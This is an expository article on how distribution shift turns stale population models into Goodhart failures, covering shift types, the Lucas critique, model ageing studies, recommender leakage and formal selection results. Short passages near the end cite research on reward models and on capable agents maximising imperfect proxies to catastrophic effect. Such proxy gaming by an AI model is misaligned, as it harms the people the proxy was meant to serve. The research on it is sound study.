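# Optimising for a population that has changed: Goodhart failures under distribution shift

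## Population models, their targets and how populations shift

A population model is a learned description of how a group of people behave or what they value, which a system uses to choose actions that affect those people. Streaming services model their viewers, hospitals model their patients, and economic forecasters have modelled whole countries since at least the 1950s. Developers fit these models to past data, but people keep changing after the data are collected. A model can therefore describe a past population well but lead to decisions that serve the present one badly. Statisticians study this problem in terms of distribution shift, which is any difference between the distribution behind a model's data and the distribution where the model is used. A related problem, which economists and AI researchers call Goodhart's law, is that a measure tends to become less useful once someone makes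 it a target.

For example, a video service might learn from last year's viewing to rank this year's videos. Its population model estimates the chance that each viewer will watch each video to the end. Its target is what it should achieve for the people it serves now. This is harder to specify, but perhaps it is that viewers find videos they are glad to have watched. The service has no record of whether viewers were glad, so it ranks videos by the predicted chance of finishing. This prediction is its proxy, the measurable or predicted quantity that a system optimises in place of its target. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the system selects whatever scores highest on its proxy. A service that moves promising videos up a few places applies little pressure, while one that searches ten million videos for the single highest score applies a lot.

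### Accuracy on past data and the value of decisions

Let X stand for what the model knows about a viewer and Y for the outcome, here whether the viewer finishes the video. Write P0 for the joint distribution of X and Y that produced last year's data, and Pt for the distribution at the present time t. Training looks for a model f with a low average loss under P0:

R0(f) = E_P0[ loss(f(X), Y) ]

What viewers get this year depends on Pt, which is not in that formula. A footnote in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which the inputs stay the same but every probability p of a "yes" becomes 1 − p. A classifier that was always right under the old distribution is then always wrong under the new one.

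For a milder example, suppose that finishing a video is exactly what matters, so that proxy and target coincide. On each visit, the service shows either a talent show or a documentary that half of all viewers finish, whatever their age. The model's only input is whether a viewer is under 30. It has learned last year's finishing rates for the talent show exactly, 80% for younger viewers and 20% for older ones, so the service shows the talent show to the young and the documentary to everyone else. The table applies that rule to last year's population and to three invented successors.

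| Population | Share under 30 | Under 30s who finish the talent show | Over 30s who finish it | Videos finished under last year's rule | Videos finished under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year (P0) | 50% | 80% | 20% | 65% | 65% |
| Older viewers join | 20% | 80% | 20% | 56% | 56% |
| Tastes cross over | 50% | 30% | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| The show fades with everyone | 50% | 60% | 10% | 55% | 55% |

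When tastes cross over, viewers finish 40% of what the service shows them. The service could reach 50% without a model by showing everyone the documentary, even though no model using that one feature could be more accurate about last year. When the talent show becomes less popular with everyone, the model's predictions for it are too high for every viewer, but the old rule is still the best one because each prediction stays on the correct side of 50%. Low error under P0 therefore does not guarantee good decisions under Pt, and error can rise without the decisions becoming wrong.

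### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

To get from P0 to Pt one needs an assumption about what carries over. Without some such constancy, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out, nobody could learn anything about the new data from the old. The usual classification of shifts goes by which part stays fixed, and it starts from the two ways of splitting a joint distribution:

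P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

The split into P(X) and P(Y | X) is convenient for predicting effects from causes, the other for predicting causes from effects.

In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, so that P0(X) ≠ Pt(X), while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business that predicts from socio-economic factors while its customers' demographics change. In the table, the covariate shift is the arrival of older viewers. If everyone saw the talent show, the overall finishing rate would drop from 50% to 32%, though the model would still be right about each age group. Real models are seldom right about every group. A straight line fitted to a curved relation fits best where last year's cases were concentrated, so it can predict badly when the cases move elsewhere, even if the relation has not changed.

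In label shift, the frequency of the outcome changes, so that P0(Y) ≠ Pt(Y), while P(X | Y) stays the same. Predicting influenza from a cough is a natural example, since the illness causes the cough. If 80% of patients with influenza cough, 20% of the others do, and 10% of all patients have influenza, then a coughing patient has it with probability 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. If an epidemic raises the share of patients with influenza to 40%, this probability rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. P(Y | X) has changed too, but Bayes' rule corrects for this by multiplying the old odds of influenza given a cough by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old, which is six here.

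In concept drift, the relation between features and outcome changes over time, so that P0(Y | X) ≠ Pt(Y | X), and no simple change in base rates accounts for it. The crossing of tastes is an example that is hard to detect from totals, because half the viewers are still under 30 and half would still finish the talent show if everyone saw it. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that this type of shift can leave the distribution of the inputs alone unchanged.

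The names for these shifts vary between fields. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" as a synonym for covariate shift and "target shift" as one for label shift, where "target" means the predicted variable, not a system's purpose. Research on data streams often uses "concept drift" for changes of every kind. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* also reports the criticism that assuming covariate shift alone, or label shift alone, is too narrow for many common tasks, and it studies shifts that combine the two, one after the other.

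The type of a shift depends partly on which features the model has. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* describes sub-population shift, in which a population consists of groups with fixed behaviour and only their shares change. Without age as a feature, the video service's model has a single finishing rate for the talent show, which falls from 50% to 32% when older viewers join. Although no viewer has changed, the relation between the model's remaining features and the outcome has, so what was covariate shift now looks like concept drift.

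Newcomers can also make it impossible to compare P0(Y | x) with Pt(Y | x), as the definitions require, because P0(Y | x) has no definite value if nobody with features x appeared under P0. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) gives a definition based on optimal transport, a method that pairs points of one distribution with points of another at the lowest total cost. The definition measures covariate shift by that cost and then compares the outcome distributions of the paired points, which need not have the same x.

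### Causes of a shift, and changes in the goal

These definitions don't specify what causes a shift. Outside drift is a change in the population caused by anything other than the system, such as changing tastes, the seasons, an epidemic or new sign-ups. Induced shift is a change caused by the system that models the population. The video service may have shown young viewers the talent show so often that they got sick of it, in which case the service partly caused the crossing of tastes. The viewing log looks the same either way, but the cause matters when the service refits its model. After outside drift, it can train on recent data and expect the new model not to affect the next month's viewers. After induced shift, the new model may change the viewers again, a loop that the theory of performative prediction describes mathematically.

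A goal can also change while behaviour stays the same. Viewers who wanted an evening's entertainment a year ago might now prefer to learn something or get to bed on time, yet still finish the talent show at the old rates. Pt equals P0 and the model's error has not risen, but the target has moved away from the proxy. Newer logs would not help, because they would record the same behaviour; the service would have to ask people what they want or find another measure. When the population changes and the goal does not, recent data can be enough, because the service lacks only up-to-date facts about how to meet that goal. The two changes often occur together, because people who want something different usually do at least a few things differently.

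### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In the 1970s, economists found that past statistical relationships could break down when used to guide policy. The British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971. *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, describes their experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy". A first-person encyclopedia entry, reposted by a blog on central banking as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes what happened across countries. As a manageable step towards controlling inflation, central banks began to set targets for a monetary aggregate, a measure of the quantity of money. Each country tended to pick the aggregate with the most stable past relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships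 had broken down, most severely for the aggregates chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

Outside drift certainly played a part, since the oil shock and a property boom and bust fell in the same years. Goodhart's evidence for a further cause was that the chosen aggregates did worst. Part of that gap could come from selection, because an aggregate picked for its steady record probably owes some of that record to luck, which does not carry over. A Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, cites 1985 work by Andersen that is consistent with Goodhart's remark. Across a range of developed economies, the aggregate that policy targeted had a different relationship to the economy from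 the others. Goodhart called the law a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her "target" is the proxy, the number that people pursue. Later writers distinguish four variants of the law. *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds the condition that a disappointing result counts as a Goodhart failure only if people, on learning of it, can see that they should have intervened differently. The fading talent show would not qualify, since the old rule was still the best one.

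The American economist Robert Lucas published a more systematic argument in 1976. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, took aim at the large statistical models with which economists compared policies. In outline such a model is

y(t+1) = F( y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t) )

where y is the state of the economy, x the outside influences on it (policy among them), ε random shocks, and θ a list of numbers, estimated from past data, that describe how people consume, invest and set prices. To compare two policies, economists ran the model forward under each and held θ fixed. Lucas replied that θ sums up decisions that people made in the light of what they expected under the old policy. If λ stands for the settings of the policy rule, then θ is really θ(λ), and a new policy changes the economy twice, once through x and once through the way people respond.

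His example of the Phillips curve, the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, shows the mechanism. Sellers see the price of their own good and cannot tell at once whether it has risen against other prices or along with them. They produce more only to the extent that inflation surprises them:

output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

Suppose b is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for years, so people expect 2%. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend. The gain disappears once people expect 4%, because actual and expected inflation are then equal. An economist relying on the past record might wrongly conclude that 4% inflation every year would raise output by 1% permanently. The value of b can also change, because sellers who are used to a volatile price level attribute more of any price rise to general inflation and respond to it less.

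Even unlimited data from before a policy change would not have solved the problem, because Lucas was comparing the true structure of the economy before the change with its true structure afterwards. He granted that forecasters made good short-term predictions by refitting their equations often and adjusting the intercepts after a run of errors, but he argued that the features behind this success "are unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation". Some economists hoped that people would adapt slowly enough for the old estimates to remain usable for a few quarters. Lucas countered with the example of an explicitly temporary income tax surcharge, which immediately raises the share of disposable income that people spend. He did not attribute all drift to policy, and in a footnote he distinguished shifts due to technological change. He was more hopeful about policies that follow announced and well-understood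 rules, for which economists might be able to estimate θ(λ).

Goodhart has described his law as containing the core of Lucas's critique, but he reported a pattern without deriving it from a theory. Lucas assumed that people make the best decisions they can under the policy they expect, and deduced that estimates made under an old policy must fail under a new one. His conclusion covers any change of policy, including one that aims at no measured quantity, whereas Goodhart's law concerns a particular regularity under pressure. But Goodhart's law also allows for the response to come from the authorities rather than the public. Goodhart noted that authorities that have set a target have a motive to show that they met it, and may change their own behaviour or tolerate manipulation by those they regulate.

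In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) fit a linear model to unaltered data from a historical cohort and apply it to a future cohort whose members know the model and can alter their recorded features at a cost. The true relation between features and outcomes is the same for both cohorts. If altering a feature by an amount a costs (c/2)a², and the model gives that feature a weight w, each person does best to alter it by w/c, which raises the prediction by w²/c. With w = 2 and c = 4, everyone adds 0.5 to the recorded feature and 1 to the predicted outcome, while actual outcomes do not change. Every prediction is then too high by the same amount, so people's ranking does not change and lowering the intercept corrects the model. If the cost depends on the percentage by which people alter a feature, those with larger true values alter it more, and the slopes have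 to be corrected instead.

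## How models lose accuracy as they age

Developers usually estimate a model's accuracy by fitting it to part of their data and testing it on the rest. If they split the data at random, both parts come from the same past period, so the test estimates R0(f), the loss under P0. Suppose the video service holds back a random fifth of last year's visits. If tastes changed on New Year's Day, its rule still scores 65% on that fifth, while present viewers finish only 40%.

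A time-ordered split uses data from before a chosen date to fit the model and later data to test it. If tastes had changed in October, fitting a model to data through September and testing it on the last three months would have shown the drop in accuracy. But this test can't reveal a change that happens after the last record.

Random splits can also overstate a model's accuracy because records from about the same time resemble each other. On a stormy day most flights from an airport are late. If half of that day's flights are in the training data, a model can learn that delays were common that day and predict the other half well, which it could not do for a future day.

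Many standard datasets can't be split by time, which would be the better test. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets that researchers use to compare models for tabular data (records in rows and columns). In 53 of them the data could have drifted over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed for a time-ordered split. They assembled eight industrial datasets with timestamps, on tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times, and compared four methods on random and time-ordered splits of the same size. Scores were generally better on the random splits, and the ranking of the methods changed. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, had a larger lead over neural networks on the random splits than on the time-ordered ones. They suggest that tree-based methods may cope less well with shifts, or may benefit more from the similarity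 between neighbouring records.

Developers who test a model on later data still have to divide the earlier data between training and validation, which is used to choose the model's settings. If they reserve the latest of these records for validation, the model trains on older ones, which leaves a longer lag between the training and test data. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports that splitting by time in this way generally did worse than splitting at random on tabular data, and examines the lag as one possible reason. Developers can reduce the lag by refitting the model to all the earlier data once they have chosen its settings.

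### Leakage from the future in recommender tests

Researchers often test recommender systems by holding back each user's last interaction and training on the rest, a method called leave-one-out. This keeps each user's own history in order, but users stop at different times. Suppose Anna rated her last film in 2015. Ben shares many of her favourites and was active until 2018, when he and Carla liked the same new releases. A model that learns from overlapping tastes connects Anna to Carla through Ben, and may recommend a 2018 film when predicting the last film Anna rated, in 2015.

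Ji, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, measured how often models trained on later data recommend items that did not exist at the time of the test. They took ten years of data from each of four sources, tested four models on users whose last interaction fell in year five, and added the later years to the training data one at a time. On the Yelp data, with all ten years included, a neural network called NeuMF recommended 5,205 such items, about 8% of its recommendations.

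Leakage can lower measured accuracy as well as raise it, because a recommended item that doesn't exist yet can never be the one the user chose. On Amazon music data, adding later years to the training set raised NeuMF's hit rate, the share of recommendation lists that contain the user's actual choice, by 40% to 66%. On Amazon electronics data, the change ranged from a 38% fall to a 14% rise. The models' ranking on electronics changed too. SASRec, which models the sequence of a user's choices, ranked last of the four without the later years and second with all of them, but it stayed first throughout on MovieLens film ratings. The experiment does not completely isolate leakage, because each added year also makes the training set larger, and even the cleanest run included year-five interactions that happened after some of the test cases.

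Sun (2023), in *Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint*, found that 59% of 88 papers from the main recommender conference between 2020 and 2022 ignored the global timeline, the single calendar on which all users' actions fall. Sun points out that this also distorts the simplest baseline, which recommends whatever is popular, because popularity is then measured over the whole dataset, which may span ten years. On MovieLens, measuring popularity over a recent period, as a real website would, improved the baseline's performance by at least 70%.

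Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025), in *Time to Split*, tested how much the choice of data split matters for models that predict a user's next item. Their most realistic test sets a common cut-off date and predicts each later interaction in turn from everything the user did before it. Across about 320 model configurations and eight datasets, they compared the rankings from different tests using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two tests put every pair of configurations in the same order and 0 if they agree on only half of the pairs. Leave-one-out had an average correlation of 0.71 with the realistic test, or agreement on roughly 86% of pairs. Another test also used a common cut-off but scored a single list against everything a user did afterwards. Its correlation was only 0.43, because this is a different task from predicting the next item.

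Leave-one-out did better at ranking the best version of each model, where its order closely matched that of the realistic test. The split also made little difference in *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026), whose simple heuristic had the best results on five of six datasets under a common cut-off, consistent with its results under leave-one-out. A ranking affected by leakage is therefore unreliable, but it may still be correct.

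*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that a time-ordered test comes closest to real use when the cut-off date applies to features, available items and preprocessing as well as the list of interactions. An item's average rating, for instance, leaks future information if a developer calculates it from the full dataset before splitting.

### Error as a function of age

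One cut-off date shows how a model does at one age. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, varied both the date and the age. They used 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, and four standard types of model, which made 128 pairs. In each of 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data ending at a random date t0, left it unchanged, and tested it on data from dT days later. They then calculated the relative error

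E_rel(dT) = MSE(t0 + dT) / MSE(t0)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since training.

They observed degradation in 91% of the pairs, though they did not say how large a rise in error counted as degradation. In some pairs the error grew gradually, at a linear rate or slower. In others it was stable for a long time and then rose sharply. In a third group the typical error stayed fairly low while the gap between good and bad cases widened, so an average would have given little warning. Some errors also rose and fell over a yearly cycle, and this pattern was stronger in a neural network for weather when it had trained on three months of data instead of a full year.

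Vela and colleagues argue that drift in the data cannot explain these patterns on its own. Their best evidence is a dataset on which a linear model stayed accurate while a neural network, given the same choice of training and test data, began to fail after about a year. This shows that the same drift can affect one model much more than another, but not that models age without drift. A model that nobody updates is a fixed function, so its expected loss can change only if the data distribution Pt changes. Vela and colleagues say they minimised the effect of drift by choosing training dates at random. But if the data drift steadily, a model of age dT has undergone dT days of drift whatever its starting date.

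They also chose datasets without abrupt changes in the outcome, but they reported no statistic that measures drift. A smooth outcome is compatible with concept drift, as the crossing of tastes showed. Moreover, they describe the data behind their explosive examples as having "very moderate and predictable growth", and growth is itself a shift. A linear model can extend a trend, while a random forest, one of their four types, averages outcomes from its training data and so can never predict a value above the highest it has seen. Suppose the outcome rises by 10 units a year, a model misses the rise entirely, and its errors had a standard deviation of 10 units at the start. After t years,

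E_rel = (10² + (10t)²) / 10² = 1 + t²

The relative error is 2 after one year, 5 after two and 10 after three, so it rises faster each year even though the drift is steady. Steady drift alone would not cause a sudden break after a year of good results. Such a break probably depends on how a particular model behaves outside the range of its training data.

A measure of drift in the data does not show whether a given model needs refitting, so monitoring after deployment also has to include the model's errors. Vela and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model explained 70% to 90% of the variance in the outcome at the time of training, so the 91% is not a general rate for models in use.

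### Comparing old and new models on the same year

Relative error has another weakness, which is that it compares two different test periods. If the later period is harder to predict for any model, the error rises even for one trained the day before. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, avoid this by testing an old model and a contemporary one on the same year. Their models predict which patients with mental health diagnoses at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, will attempt suicide within a year. They define the ageing effect as

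A(Δ) = 1/(T − Δ) × Σ (AUC_t − AUC_{t−Δ}) / (AUC_t − 0.5), summed over t = Δ+1, …, T

The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who goes on to attempt suicide than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5. Δ is the old model's age in years, and T is the number of years of data. AUC_t and AUC_{t−Δ} are both measured on patients from year t, the first for the model trained that year and the second for the model trained Δ years earlier. The numerator is the AUC the old model has lost relative to the new one, and the denominator is the new model's advantage over guessing. Dividing the sum by T − Δ, the number of terms, gives the average.

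For example, take four years of data and models that are two years old. In year 3 the new model has an AUC of 0.80 and the old one 0.77, a loss of 0.03 / 0.30, or 10%. In year 4 the figures are 0.85 and 0.78, a loss of 0.07 / 0.35, or 20%. A(2) is the average, 15%.

Using the same test year mattered here. Models trained on a single year's patients had an average AUC of 0.763 on patients from that year, while models from earlier years averaged 0.829 on patients from 2020. The patients from 2020 were probably just easier to predict, but comparing these averages would suggest that the models improved with age.

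Xiong and colleagues compared five ways of fitting the model, including their own, ADAPT. The table gives the average losses at Mass General Brigham for the four methods that use data from earlier years.

| Method | Use of earlier years | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | Guards against the worst mixture of past and current models that still fits current data | 2.57% | 7.65% |
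| Maximin | Guards against the worst case across all periods | 3.47% | 5.16% |
| Pooled | Fits one model to all data so far | 5.14% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | Pulls the current model towards similar earlier ones | 6.46% | 18.0% |

The fifth method, which trains on only the current year, lost more than 17% after eight years. Maximin lost the least over that span, but A(Δ) compares each method only with a fresh version of itself, and Maximin was weak from the start. In its worst year, a fresh Maximin model had an AUC of 0.721, compared with 0.833 for ADAPT. A hospital choosing between old models would care more about AUC than A(Δ). On 2020 patients, ADAPT averaged an AUC of 0.881 and Maximin 0.808.

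AUC also doesn't measure calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If every predicted risk doubles, the patients' ranking stays the same, and so does the AUC, but more patients cross any fixed threshold for treatment. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes research on models of acute kidney injury that continued to rank patients about as well over nine years while their predicted probabilities became less accurate.

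### How quickly models age

Performance dropped by an average of 20% on Wild-Time, a 2022 benchmark of five datasets that change over time, according to Rubachev and colleagues. Losses can vary widely between tasks. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021), Luu, Khashabi and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, on eight tasks. Like Xiong and colleagues, they fixed the test period and varied the age of the training data. They scored the classification tasks by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, on a scale of 0 to 100. Over five years, the score for identifying a US politician's party from a tweet fell by as much as 40 points, while the score for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review fell by as little as 1.

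Degradation differs between tasks even when the kind of text is the same. On tweets, the degradation score was 0.96 points per time step for recognising whether a name refers to a person, a place or an organisation, against 7.72 for predicting party affiliation. Part of the reason may be label shift, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020. Further training on recent unlabelled text helped only a little, while fine-tuning on labelled examples from the period of use helped much more. This suggests that the models mainly lacked information about how text related to labels in that period. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, so the contrast between tasks is probably a better guide than the exact scores.

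Some models do better on later data. *Drift Happens* (2026) tested image models on Yearbook, a collection of American school portraits spanning more than a century. One large vision transformer dropped from 91.0% accuracy to 70.7% on later photographs, while a large convolutional network rose from 85.9% to 91.4%. Later photographs may be easier to classify, so a rise like this doesn't necessarily mean that the model suits the later period especially well.

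Medical models can also age slowly. Guan and colleagues describe a test of four models that predict, at emergency admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. The test used 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. The models' performance declined gradually over two and a half years, and they remained effective for more than a year after training.

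## When drift becomes a Goodhart failure

A model can become outdated without anyone acting on its predictions. If the video service stopped making recommendations but left its model running, the model would still lose accuracy as tastes changed. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. An outdated model therefore leads to a Goodhart failure only if selecting what it scores highest opens or widens the gap between proxy and goal.

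### The four variants and stale models

Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator who wants a high value of the goal G but can act only on the proxy M. The regulator sets a cut-off c and permits only options with M ≥ c, so a higher cut-off means more optimisation pressure.

In regressional Goodhart, M is G plus random noise. Options with a high M tend to have a high G, but they also tend to have positive noise, so G is usually lower than M suggests. Every inexact proxy has this problem. A stale model can have it even if its scores were once exact, because random changes in what people value have the same effect as noise.

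Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches extreme values of the proxy, where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. A developer may have fitted a straight line to a curve that looked straight over the observed range, or a different process may take over beyond some point, as when the relation between height and wind speed changes above the atmosphere's boundary layer. A model fitted to old data can fail this way if people's responses have since changed mainly at the top of the range, where few ordinary cases lie.

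In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention changes the relationship it relies on. For example, someone might use a model of wind speeds to place so many windmills that they alter the wind. Drift that the regulator didn't cause cannot produce this variant, but deploying an accurate model can make it outdated, as in the Lucas critique of economic policy models.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own goals respond to the proxy. In a well-known and possibly untrue story, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Another example is the people in Hennessy and Goodhart's model who alter their recorded features. Ageing does not create such people, but video makers have more time to learn what a model rewards when a service leaves it unchanged for years.

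### Is ageing alone a case of Goodhart's law?

A model can become outdated even if nobody optimises anything, so one might object that drift has nothing to do with Goodhart's law. If tastes change, a forecaster who only publishes predictions will be as wrong as a service that acts on them.

Mateusz takes a broader view in the LessWrong typology of Goodhart problems mentioned earlier. The typology includes "transfer failure", in which someone learns a relationship correctly but the environment changes before they act on it. It even treats adversarial Goodhart as a special case of such a change. Mateusz considers it unimportant whether a person learned the wrong relationship or learned one that later stopped holding, since either way they lack the one they need when they act. That is reasonable for someone choosing an action, but it doesn't address the practical question of whether optimising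 less would reduce the problem.

A constructed example separates the two effects. Suppose the video service gives each video a score M that exactly equals its value to viewers last year, G0, measured in standard deviations from the average. Its present value is

Gt = r G0 + √(1 − r²) e

where e is a standard normal variable independent of G0, which is also standard normal. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between last year's values and this year's. The mean squared error of the scores is

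E[(M − Gt)²] = (1 − r)² + (1 − r²) = 2(1 − r)

which is 0.4 if r is 0.8. This error is due to ageing, and it exists across the whole catalogue even if the service never recommends anything. Across the catalogue, overestimates and underestimates cancel, so the average of M − Gt is zero. They don't cancel among videos with a high score m, where the average shortfall is

E[M − Gt | M = m] = (1 − r)m

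With r = 0.8, the top 10% of videos have a mean score of 1.755 but deliver 1.404, a shortfall of 0.351. The top 1% have a mean score of 2.665 but deliver 2.132, a shortfall of 0.533. Stricter selection widens the shortfall, so it counts as a regressional Goodhart failure, even though nobody gamed the scores and they contained no noise last year. The objection is therefore right about the error of 0.4 but wrong about the shortfall among recommended videos.

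Selection still helps in this example. The top 1% deliver more than the top 10%, and viewers always get 80% of the value the scores predict. A service with no better score should keep choosing the videos with the highest M. The only mistakes would be to expect the full 2.665 or to keep using the old scores when better ones are available.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) derives a similar fixed proportion between the real gain and the shortfall for a system that picks the best of N candidates on a noisy proxy. Both grow with the winning score, which rises roughly in line with √(2 ln N). Doubling the score reached with a thousand candidates would therefore require searching about a trillion.

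*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that the gap widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent. Intent plays no part in this example. But the scores are the same as last year, when there was no gap at any cut-off, so the gap depends on the population as well as the proxy.

### A drift that makes strong selection harmful

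A different change in taste can make stronger selection counterproductive. Suppose that high scores go to exciting videos, and that viewers have since grown tired of the most exciting ones, so that

Gt = G0 − 0.2 G0²

Present value now rises with the score to a peak of 1.25 at a score of 2.5, then falls to zero at a score of 5. The table compares this with the first example.

| Videos selected | Mean score | Present value, first example (r = 0.8) | Present value, second example |
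|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Top 10% | 1.755 | 1.404 | 1.105 |
| Top 1% | 2.665 | 2.132 | 1.225 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.367 | 2.694 | 1.086 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.959 | 3.167 | 0.814 |

The best cut-off is at about the top 1.4%, and any stricter cut-off selects videos that viewers like less. The highest score among ten million videos would probably be slightly above 5, and viewers would like that video no better than one picked at random.

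The usual measures of accuracy are misleading here. Across the whole catalogue, the correlation between score and present value is higher in the second example than in the first (0.96 against 0.80), and the mean squared error is lower (0.12 against 0.40). Yet strong selection does harm only in the second example. The problem has little effect on these measures because very few videos have scores high enough to show it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore argues that a correlation in a reference distribution is only limited evidence for a proxy, and that developers should validate the proxy under the selection pressure it will guide.

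*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar theorem. Under its assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises an imperfect proxy causes a catastrophe, but however tightly the proxy's information about the true goal is limited, some proxy improves on the present state of affairs if it is optimised weakly enough. The paper calls this "Goldilocks' Law".

### Heavy-tailed discrepancies

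Nobody has to assume a curve like this one to get a reversal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as

M = G + ξ

where ξ is the discrepancy between proxy and goal, and assume in most of their results that it is independent of G. They keep only the top fraction α of options by M and study what happens to G as α shrinks. The result depends on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how quickly the probability of very large values falls. A normal distribution has a light tail, with almost no values more than five standard deviations from the mean. A power law has a heavy tail. If the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−2.5), for instance, then doubling x makes this only 5.7 times less likely, however large x already is.

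An example with two videos, one with a true value of 1 and the other with a true value of 0, shows why tails matter. To reach a cut-off m, the better video needs a discrepancy of at least m − 1 and the worse one needs at least m. The table shows the better video's probability of reaching the cut-off divided by the worse one's.

| Distribution of the discrepancy | Cut-off of 3 | Cut-off of 5 |
|---|---|---|
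| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 17 | 110 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x proportional to x^(−2.5) | 2.8 | 1.7 |

With normal noise, the better video's advantage grows as the cut-off gets stricter. With exponential noise, the advantage stays the same. With power-law noise, it shrinks towards nothing, because almost any video that scores so highly does so through an enormous discrepancy, so a difference of 1 in true value hardly matters.

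El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results follow this pattern. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential, the average goal among the selected options rises and then levels off. With power-law noise, the average rises at first, because most discrepancies are small, and then falls back to the average of all the options. Optimising past the peak undoes the gain from weaker optimisation. It cannot make the selected options worse on average than a random choice, because with independent noise a better option is at least as likely to pass the cut-off as a worse one.

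A heavy tail is not always harmful. If the goal has a heavier power-law tail than the discrepancy, extreme scores mostly reflect real value, so M is an excellent guide at the top. For heavy-tailed noise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rough lower limit of √(ρ^(−2) − 1) on the share of options selected, where ρ is the correlation between M and G. If ρ is 0.99, the share should be no smaller than about 14%. They found this limit far too strict in one case with a heavy-tailed goal, where harm began only at about one option in four million, not at one in 256. With normal noise, as in the first constructed example, selection keeps helping even though the correlation is only 0.8.

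*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves limits of this kind for broader classes of distributions. If an independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the options above the cut-off are no better than average in the limit. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper bound, the value of the selected options grows without limit. The paper also examines two open reward models, which predict how much people would like a language model's answers. One model's scores for 16,000 generated answers were roughly normal, which suggests light-tailed errors, but Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of true value.

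### When the discrepancy depends on the value

The assumption that the discrepancy M − Gt is independent of the present value is especially doubtful when a population has drifted. In the first constructed example, a video that has gone out of favour has a score that is too high because its present value is low. The covariance between the discrepancy and the present value is −(1 − r), or −0.2.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. They first take G and ξ to be jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high cut-off m, the average goal among the selected options is then approximately

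E[G | M > m] ≈ m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The first constructed example has a = 1, b = 0.4 and c = −0.2, which gives 0.8m, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi require the goal to vary more than the discrepancy, which here means r must exceed 0.5. This condition is stricter than necessary, since selection helps in the example whenever r is above zero.

They call this case "benign" because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected options goes to zero. In the constructed example, the correlation between score and present value drops from 0.80 in the whole catalogue to 0.38 in the top 1%, because scores in the top 1% are so similar that they explain little of the remaining variation in value. A falling correlation therefore does not show that selection has become harmful. Measuring the value delivered at each cut-off is a better test.

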